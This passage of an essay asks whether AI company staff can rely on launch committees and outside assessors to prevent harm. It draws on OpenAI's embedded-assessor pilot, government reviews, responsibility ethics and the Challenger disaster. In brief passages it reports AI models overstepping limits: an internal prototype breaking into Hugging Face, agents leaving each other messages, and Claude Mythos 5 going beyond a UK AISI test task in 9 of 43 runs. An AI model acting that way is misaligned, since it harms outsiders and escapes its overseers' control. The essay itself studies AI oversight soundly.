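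Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's role is closer to contract work than to an audit. He thinks the four are good choices and credits OpenAI for doing this voluntarily, but he also thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and they can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

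That restriction on internal models is unfortunate. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was an internal model, so under these terms the public would not have learned what Transluce thought of it. The SSC would have, because it gets the complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful part of the deal, since Transluce can't stop a launch but can report directly to a committee that can, bypassing the managers who want to launch. It can also take complaints about access straight to the committee. The committee is part-time and has no known staff of its own, so it should find six weeks of outside work useful.

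The terms for talking to employees are more restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no industry standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

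Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. A company has some reason to want this, since one engineer's guess could otherwise be published as a finding. But if one of the staff who noticed OpenAI's agents leaving each other messages in May wanted to tell an assessor about it now, and wasn't on the list, the company would have to know first. That person might well say nothing. For a worried builder, the pilot is much less private than the anonymous channels that California requires.

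OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Announcing a fault early helps attackers, which is also why software companies get time to fix security flaws before they are made public. But the delay means that a model may already be on sale when the public reads about a fault, unless OpenAI makes fixing it a condition of launch.

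### What governments can do about a launch

OpenAI and Anthropic do not need government approval to launch a new model in the United States, Britain or the European Union, though some officials have other powers.

| Outside check | Can it stop a launch? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews and OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Criticise, within agreed limits on publication; Transluce also informs the SSC, which can stop one |
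| UK AI Security Institute | No | Test models and publish the results |
| Voluntary US federal review | Not as far as the public knows | Unclear, because the details are not public |
| SB 53, California's frontier AI law | Not in advance | Penalise a company for breaking its own published framework |
| EU code of practice and the AI Act behind it | Not in advance | Ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing |

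The UK institute comes closest to checking the gatekeepers' competence, because it tests the models itself without having to rely on the company's account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test, in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and did things that affected real people and organisations. The institute published these results in August, and Anthropic followed with its own investigation.

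The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, as it usually did then, but it has since changed that practice. So a government tester made much the same kind of mistake as the companies, and it again affected outsiders. The tester's technical skill and independence from the company did not prevent it. Testing with the safeguards off also shows what a model can do, which can differ from what customers will be able to make it do.

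The American arrangements are harder to assess. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had to go through a voluntary federal review, whose details the government had not released. An official might well persuade a company to wait, but a builder can't reasonably rely on a review without knowing what it covers or what happens after a bad result.

On 29 September the White House added a public agreement, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". That seems fair as long as the commitments stay voluntary, but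 Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make them binding. The accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as a way to keep its commitments.

The California and European rules carry penalties, but companies largely write the documents that regulators hold them to. If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain assessment, thinks this has happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays his charge that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the weaker one has no binding rules on internal use.

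Amodei replied to Calvin at length, arguing that the second framework is necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because companies are still learning which precautions work, and a company that risked a fine whenever it changed its methods might stop trying better ones. But if Calvin has read the document correctly, an Anthropic builder who relies on the company's rules for internal use is relying on promises that California probably can't enforce.

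## Whether the excuse holds when the gatekeepers are imperfect

Gatekeepers at AI companies have stopped some models, approved others and later regretted it, and missed some dangers. A builder who follows the news can't reasonably believe that gatekeepers catch every danger. Premise 5 of Ruth's argument is that someone with good grounds for trusting others to prevent a harm is not to blame if those others fail. This leaves open how good the others have to be at preventing harm.

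### Dividing the work

The case for trusting even imperfect gatekeepers is strong, because a large company can't function if everyone decides everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people help build a model, any of them can veto the launch, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them blocks a safe model is more than 99%. The company would have to ignore vetoes or stop launching models.

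Most builders also see only part of the evidence. An engineer who finds that a model can write malware may not know that a colleague has built a filter to stop it. A committee that sees both facts can judge better than either person alone. In *Reclaiming the system*, Herzog also examines how organisations deal with divided knowledge, but she does not accept that this makes employees mere cogs.

Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, calls the general argument the division of moral labour. People in a professional role attend to only some of the reasons for and against an action, because the institution as a whole considers the rest. A defence lawyer argues one side of a case because somebody else argues the other. Ruth could similarly focus on making the model good at writing software and leave the dangers to the launch committee.

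Applbaum, a critic of this argument, thinks its defenders face two challenges. The first, a factual one, is to explain how everyone's narrow work adds up to a good result and to show that the necessary conditions hold. Ruth would have to show that the committee meets the five conditions on a gatekeeper. If the committee has almost no time to study the tests, as with GPT-4o, her argument is in trouble on the facts alone.

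The other challenge, a conceptual one, is that even if an institution is right to let people ignore certain reasons, it doesn't follow that each person ought to ignore them. Applbaum points out that a society may benefit from many conflicting beliefs, but that this gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one. He concludes that institutions and roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions to do what otherwise would be morally prohibited".

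His most vivid example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI for years, executed him after the Revolution, and then executed the members of each faction that lost power. His professional detachment evidently didn't depend on who gave the orders. Ruth could ask herself whether she would still say that others decide if her company replaced the launch committee with three salespeople. If she would, she has never been relying on the committee's judgement.

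Applbaum writes mainly about jobs that require people to act against somebody, such as a litigator's or a campaign strategist's. Ruth's job isn't like that, since improving a model's programming harms nobody by itself. Suppose, though, that it would be reckless to build this model if anyone could use it. Her job title wouldn't make building it acceptable, but a committee that kept dangerous models off the market might, because it would reduce the risk. Similarly, a chemist may make a strong painkiller for pharmacists to dispense, but not for a street stall to sell. The division of labour is therefore a good reason to trust gatekeepers only if they are competent.

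### A smaller share of the blame

On a more modest view, a weak committee reduces Ruth's blame without removing it. If the committee catches most dangerous models, she takes a smaller risk with other people's safety than she would at a company with no committee. And if its members approve a model without reading the tests, they have done something wrong that she hasn't.

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) explains how someone can be responsible for part of a disaster. After a huge oil spill, it may be impossible to name one person who caused all the damage, but it is easier to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. They are responsible for that mistake, even if not for the whole disaster. Similarly, if Ruth knew that the launch tests left out hacking and didn't mention it, she is to blame for her silence, which is a much smaller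 wrong than stealing a hospital's records.

Braham and van Hees call this situation fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They distinguish it from a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible.

If two people knowingly ignore the same warning, the second doesn't make the first any less careless. So blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If it were, a company could make its builders almost blameless by setting up more committees.

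In a survey experiment, Knight and Goldstein found that people blamed a company less for wrongdoing when its organisation was more fragmented. The blame didn't move to other parts of the organisation, and the total fell. This may help explain why "others decide" sounds convincing, but it isn't a reason to accept the excuse.

The position is plausible but vague, because nobody has a scale for blame. Ruth can conclude from it that relying on a good committee is more excusable than relying on a bad one, but not whether a mediocre committee removes half of her blame or a tenth of it.

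### Many hands

Other philosophers are less willing to excuse Ruth. Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, remarks that engineers can avoid responsibility quite well by pointing to "the organization", much as other people point to fate. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argues that the problem of many hands doesn't justify this. He prefers to ask what each person did and what excuse each had, and he rejects the idea that responsibility belongs only to whoever is at the top or only to the group.

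Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A common reply is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which is often true in a large company. But if that excuses Ruth, it also excuses her replacement, and the next one, until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else was about to do the same thing.

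He is similarly unimpressed by people who claim they had no choice. They usually mean that they didn't choose their options. Ruth may have had no say over the launch date, but she still chose what to do in the weeks before it.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further. His Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer (2018), *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, holds people accountable for a wrong that they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". In Kutz (2000), *Complicitous Accountability*, he gives the example of the firebombing of Dresden and considers every participant implicated. For Kutz, taking part is enough to make a person accountable in some form, but how others should respond depends on who is responding and what the person did.

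Two of Kutz's other examples are closer to Ruth's situation. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as consumer products. In the other, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. Her defence is "I only work in the lab." Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't leave the project out when she describes her work.

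Miriam's defence is almost the same as Ruth's. The important difference between their cases is that people buy land mines to injure others, whereas nobody at Ruth's company wanted criminals to break into a hospital. Ruth and her colleagues shared the aim of launching a useful product. On Kutz's principle she took part in the launch, and if the launch was reckless, she took part in something reckless, but it would be a stretch to say she took part in the theft.

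Pauer-Studer objects instead that Kutz relies too much on people being psychologically unable to separate their own work from the project, since some people manage it very easily. Her own test is whether someone's description of their job is compatible with the institution they work for. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted corruption and unauthorised killings in concentration camps. Morgen took real risks and saw himself as a servant of justice, but he worked in a system that had made justice impossible.

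No AI company is remotely comparable to the SS, but the test can still apply to an ordinary job. Suppose a safety tester tells her friends that she makes sure the launch committee has the facts. If the committee never reads her reports, she isn't doing the job she describes, even if her work is careful and she describes it this way for years without discomfort.

Kutz's view also implies that people who deserve little or no blame should still care about what happened. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, imagines a member of the Dresden bombing force who says he doesn't care what happened because he had no effect on the number of people killed. Most people would find something wrong with him. Ruth might likewise have a complete excuse for the break-in and still be wrong to shrug when her friend asks about it. She ought at least to want to know how it happened, especially if she is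 about to start work on the next model.

### The builder as another gatekeeper

On the most demanding view, a builder who knows the gatekeepers are failing has a duty to do something about it. If Ruth notices that the smoke alarm in her building doesn't work, she has a reason to act that her sleeping neighbours don't, even though nobody put her in charge of alarms.

Thompson's 2017 essay supports a version of this, arguing that people who have the knowledge and power to correct a defective organisation but fail to do so may be responsible for the resulting harm. He is thinking mainly of senior officials. Builders often have the knowledge without the power, so less is required of them. A builder can tell the people who have the power, check that they have understood, and refuse to vouch for a result she thinks is wrong. A review of Thompson's book *Restoring Responsibility* explains that he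 judges low-level officials by what an average official could accomplish in their circumstances. By that standard, a builder who can't cancel a launch could still be expected to email her concerns to the people who can.

A duty to report a failure and leave the decision to the committee doesn't bring back the 500 vetoes, though a defender of the division of labour might object that it does. A failure is also different from a disagreement. If the committee read Ruth's result, understood it and decided that the filters were strong enough, it did its job, even if she would have decided otherwise. If it never received the result, or approved the model based on a statement she knows is false, it can't do its job.

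How much can be expected of a builder also depends on what she could lose. It is reasonable to expect her to ask an awkward question in a meeting, but much harder to insist that she risk her savings or her visa.

A more awkward objection is that this duty seems to reward builders for not looking at test results, since only those who read the results might have to act on them. The answer depends on whether a builder who never read them has a good excuse for not knowing what they showed.

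### What a builder may reasonably believe

Like Sliwa, Thompson does not excuse negligent ignorance. He does not excuse deliberate ignorance either, so the colleague who avoids the file in order to say he didn't know has no excuse. But if Ruth trusts the committee for good reasons and turns out to be wrong, she has a strong excuse on nearly every view here. Kutz might still hold her accountable, though not in the same way as someone who knew.

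It is difficult to decide what counts as negligent. Thompson thinks the standard should depend partly on how important the possible outcomes are, so a builder should take more care over a model that can attack hospitals than over one that recommends films. He also argues that people can be negligent without foreseeing the exact mistake, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as when there are strong incentives to finish a job quickly. Thompson is writing about executives, who have more power than builders to prevent such mistakes. Still, a builder who has seen her company set three launch dates before it began testing has good reason to expect another rushed test.

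Published evidence of past failures ends the excuse of a builder who had simply assumed that somebody competent was in charge. For other builders, much depends on whether the evidence is about the gatekeepers they rely on now. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods date from October 2026, so an Anthropic builder should take them seriously. The story of ChatGPT's launch is about an OpenAI board that had much weaker rights to information than its successor. Meta's chatbot guidelines shouldn't make a Google engineer distrust her own reviewers, though they might prompt her to ask who those reviewers are.

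An OpenAI builder should also count her gatekeepers' successes. If she knows about both the flattering update and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, she could reasonably believe that her gatekeepers catch some dangerous models, but not that they catch nearly all of them. The published evidence therefore limits how much she can rely on other people, but it doesn't show that she can't rely on them at all.

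Even a careful person in her position has a full-time job and can't be expected to read all of this. Nobody could blame her for missing a footnote in a legal filing, but she could reasonably be blamed for missing a story that her whole team discussed at lunch.

### When two checks are really one

Many companies have more than one check. Suppose that an internal safety group and a board committee each catch 80% of dangerous launches and miss 20%. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the two checks fail independently, the chance that both miss a given dangerous launch is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

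Now suppose that the board committee bases its decision entirely on the safety group's tests. If the tests miss a danger, the committee will miss it too, so 20% of dangerous launches get through, the same as with one check alone. Ruth might see two approvals and assume that only 4% get through, when the real figure is five times that.

If one launch in 50 is dangerous and the company launches 50 models a year, a dangerous model would get through independent checks about once every 25 years, but through checks that fail together about once every five years.

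Ruth could also look for problems herself. Suppose she has her own evidence, notices half of all dangerous launches, and can get somebody to act on what she finds.

| How the two checks work | Missed, per 100 dangerous launches | Missed if Ruth also looks |
|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 4 | 2 |
| The second simply copies the first half the time, and is otherwise independent | 12 | 6 |
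| Both rely on the same tests and fail together | 20 | 10 |

Ruth is a mediocre check, much worse than either of the official ones. Yet she stops ten dangerous launches out of 100 when the official checks fail together, compared with two when they fail independently. A third committee reading the same tests would stop none. This is the best argument for treating builders as additional gatekeepers, and it only requires them to know something the committee doesn't, not to be cleverer.

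But if everything Ruth knows also comes from the safety group's tests, her approval is worth no more than the third committee's. She would do better to ask what each gatekeeper looked at than to count how many approved.

### The night before Challenger

The best-known case of engineers warning against a launch is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

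The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening before the launch. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight. Its engineers knew that cold hardened the boosters' O-rings. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), soot had got past the first ring. The engineers recommended not launching below that temperature.

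NASA's managers disputed this on a conference call. One said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he wouldn't launch if Thiokol was against it. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw nobody was listening. A senior vice-president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch.

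Lund testified that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night its staff tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't.

The managers also relied on the second O-ring to seal if the first didn't. But since December 1982 NASA had classed the seal as a part without a backup, and Boisjoly feared that the cold would delay the first ring so long that the second might not work either. Like the two committees that read the same tests, both rings could fail from a single cause.

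NASA's most senior decision-makers never heard about the argument. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, heard that there had been a concern but that the engineers had resolved it. He also saw a document from Thiokol recommending the launch.

Boisjoly believed in the division of labour. He testified that managers had the right to listen to an engineer and then make their own decision, and that he "really did all [he] could to stop the launch". His excuse is about as good as a builder's can be, because he had shared what he knew, with his evidence, with the gatekeepers he could reach while there was still time to act on it.

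At the end of the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly could have objected again, but he had been arguing all evening, his employer had just announced its position, and the people on the line had already heard the engineers' case. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call. The NASA managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his worries. They then telephoned the shuttle programme's manager about other matters and apparently didn't mention the O-rings. So a builder can do what the most demanding position requires and still fail to prevent the harm.

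The comparison has limits because a builder's worry about an AI model is often vaguer than Boisjoly's. He was worried about one part on one cold morning, and waiting for warmer weather would have removed the danger. Delaying a model may not help unless somebody knows what to fix. A builder may therefore find it harder to tell whether managers have ignored her or reasonably disagreed.

### The charge of hindsight

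Builders can object that this is unfair, because any warning looks obvious once something has gone wrong. The Challenger case partly answers that objection, because people could see that the engineers' warning was serious before the accident happened. The engineers gave it the night before the launch, on written charts, with a specific temperature.

Even so, the evidence was less clear than it looks now. Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to him that five of the seals had held, so any proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong, and Boisjoly agreed. A manager could reasonably think the data inconclusive, but it was a mistake to treat inconclusive data as a reason to launch.

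One fair test of builders' trust is whether it would have been reasonable if the launch had gone well. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, and a manager had waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Anyone who relied on those waivers without asking about them was just as careless on the flights that landed safely. The commission said that NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

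The same test can protect Ruth. If the committee was good and she had checked, a later break-in at a hospital doesn't make her trust unreasonable, because even a system that catches 96% of dangerous launches will eventually miss one. But if she knew the committee hadn't read the tests, she was wrong to rely on it on the day of the launch, whether or not anyone later attacked a hospital.

### Three builders at one company

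Suppose that three of Ruth's colleagues, Omar, Beth and Ines, also worked on the model that the criminals used.

Omar keeps the chips running during training and never sees a test result. He knows that the launch committee has held back a model before and that its members don't earn a bonus for launching on time. He has a nearly complete excuse. If the company lets any employee request a summary of the tests, as OpenAI does, a careful person in his position would probably have asked for one, at least after reading about failures at his own company. His failure to ask is a small fault if the summary would only have reassured him, but a more serious one if the first page would have shown that nobody had tested the model for hacking.

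Beth works on the model's programming skills. A week before launch, she sees on an internal page that the model complied with 30 of 100 test requests to write malware, when the company's limit is five. On Friday the committee approves the launch. The committee may still have done its job, because another team may have added a filter after the test. Beth should ask whether one did, and her next step depends on the answer.

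If someone shows her that the filter works, she can go back to her job with a better excuse than before. If the committee saw the result and accepted the risk for reasons she finds weak, she is in roughly Boisjoly's position. She can object in writing and take the matter to the board's safety committee, and if the launch still goes ahead, she has a strong excuse for that launch. She would then have to decide whether she can work on the next model under the same people. If the committee never saw the result, she has to make sure it does before Monday. If she sees the 30 and asks nobody, she can hardly claim she was relying on the committee, because she had a specific reason to doubt that it knew.

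Ines runs the hacking tests and writes the page that the committee reads. She can't rely on the committee to notice what she leaves out. In *The Responsibility of Advisers*, Thompson (2004) notes that when a Chinese emperor's decisions went wrong, his ministers could reportedly expect to have their feet cut off or to be pickled in brine. Modern advisers usually escape all responsibility unless they deceived someone. Thompson thinks the modern standard is too lenient, and he criticises attempts to absolve advisers completely by appealing to causation, intention or role alone. He is writing about one kind of government adviser, but his argument applies at least as well to Ines, because the committee has no other source for what she tells it.

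Suppose she had one week and only simple tools, and she knows that a determined attacker would get more out of the model. If she writes only "no dangerous capability found", she will mislead the committee even if every word is true. She would share responsibility for the launch with the people who approved it, and her excuse would be the weakest of the three. The short deadline would be a reason for running fewer tests, but not for failing to mention how few she ran.

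If she clearly explains the limits of her tests and the committee launches anyway, her position is much better. She should still check the final version of the page, because a manager who wants to keep the launch date may have shortened it.
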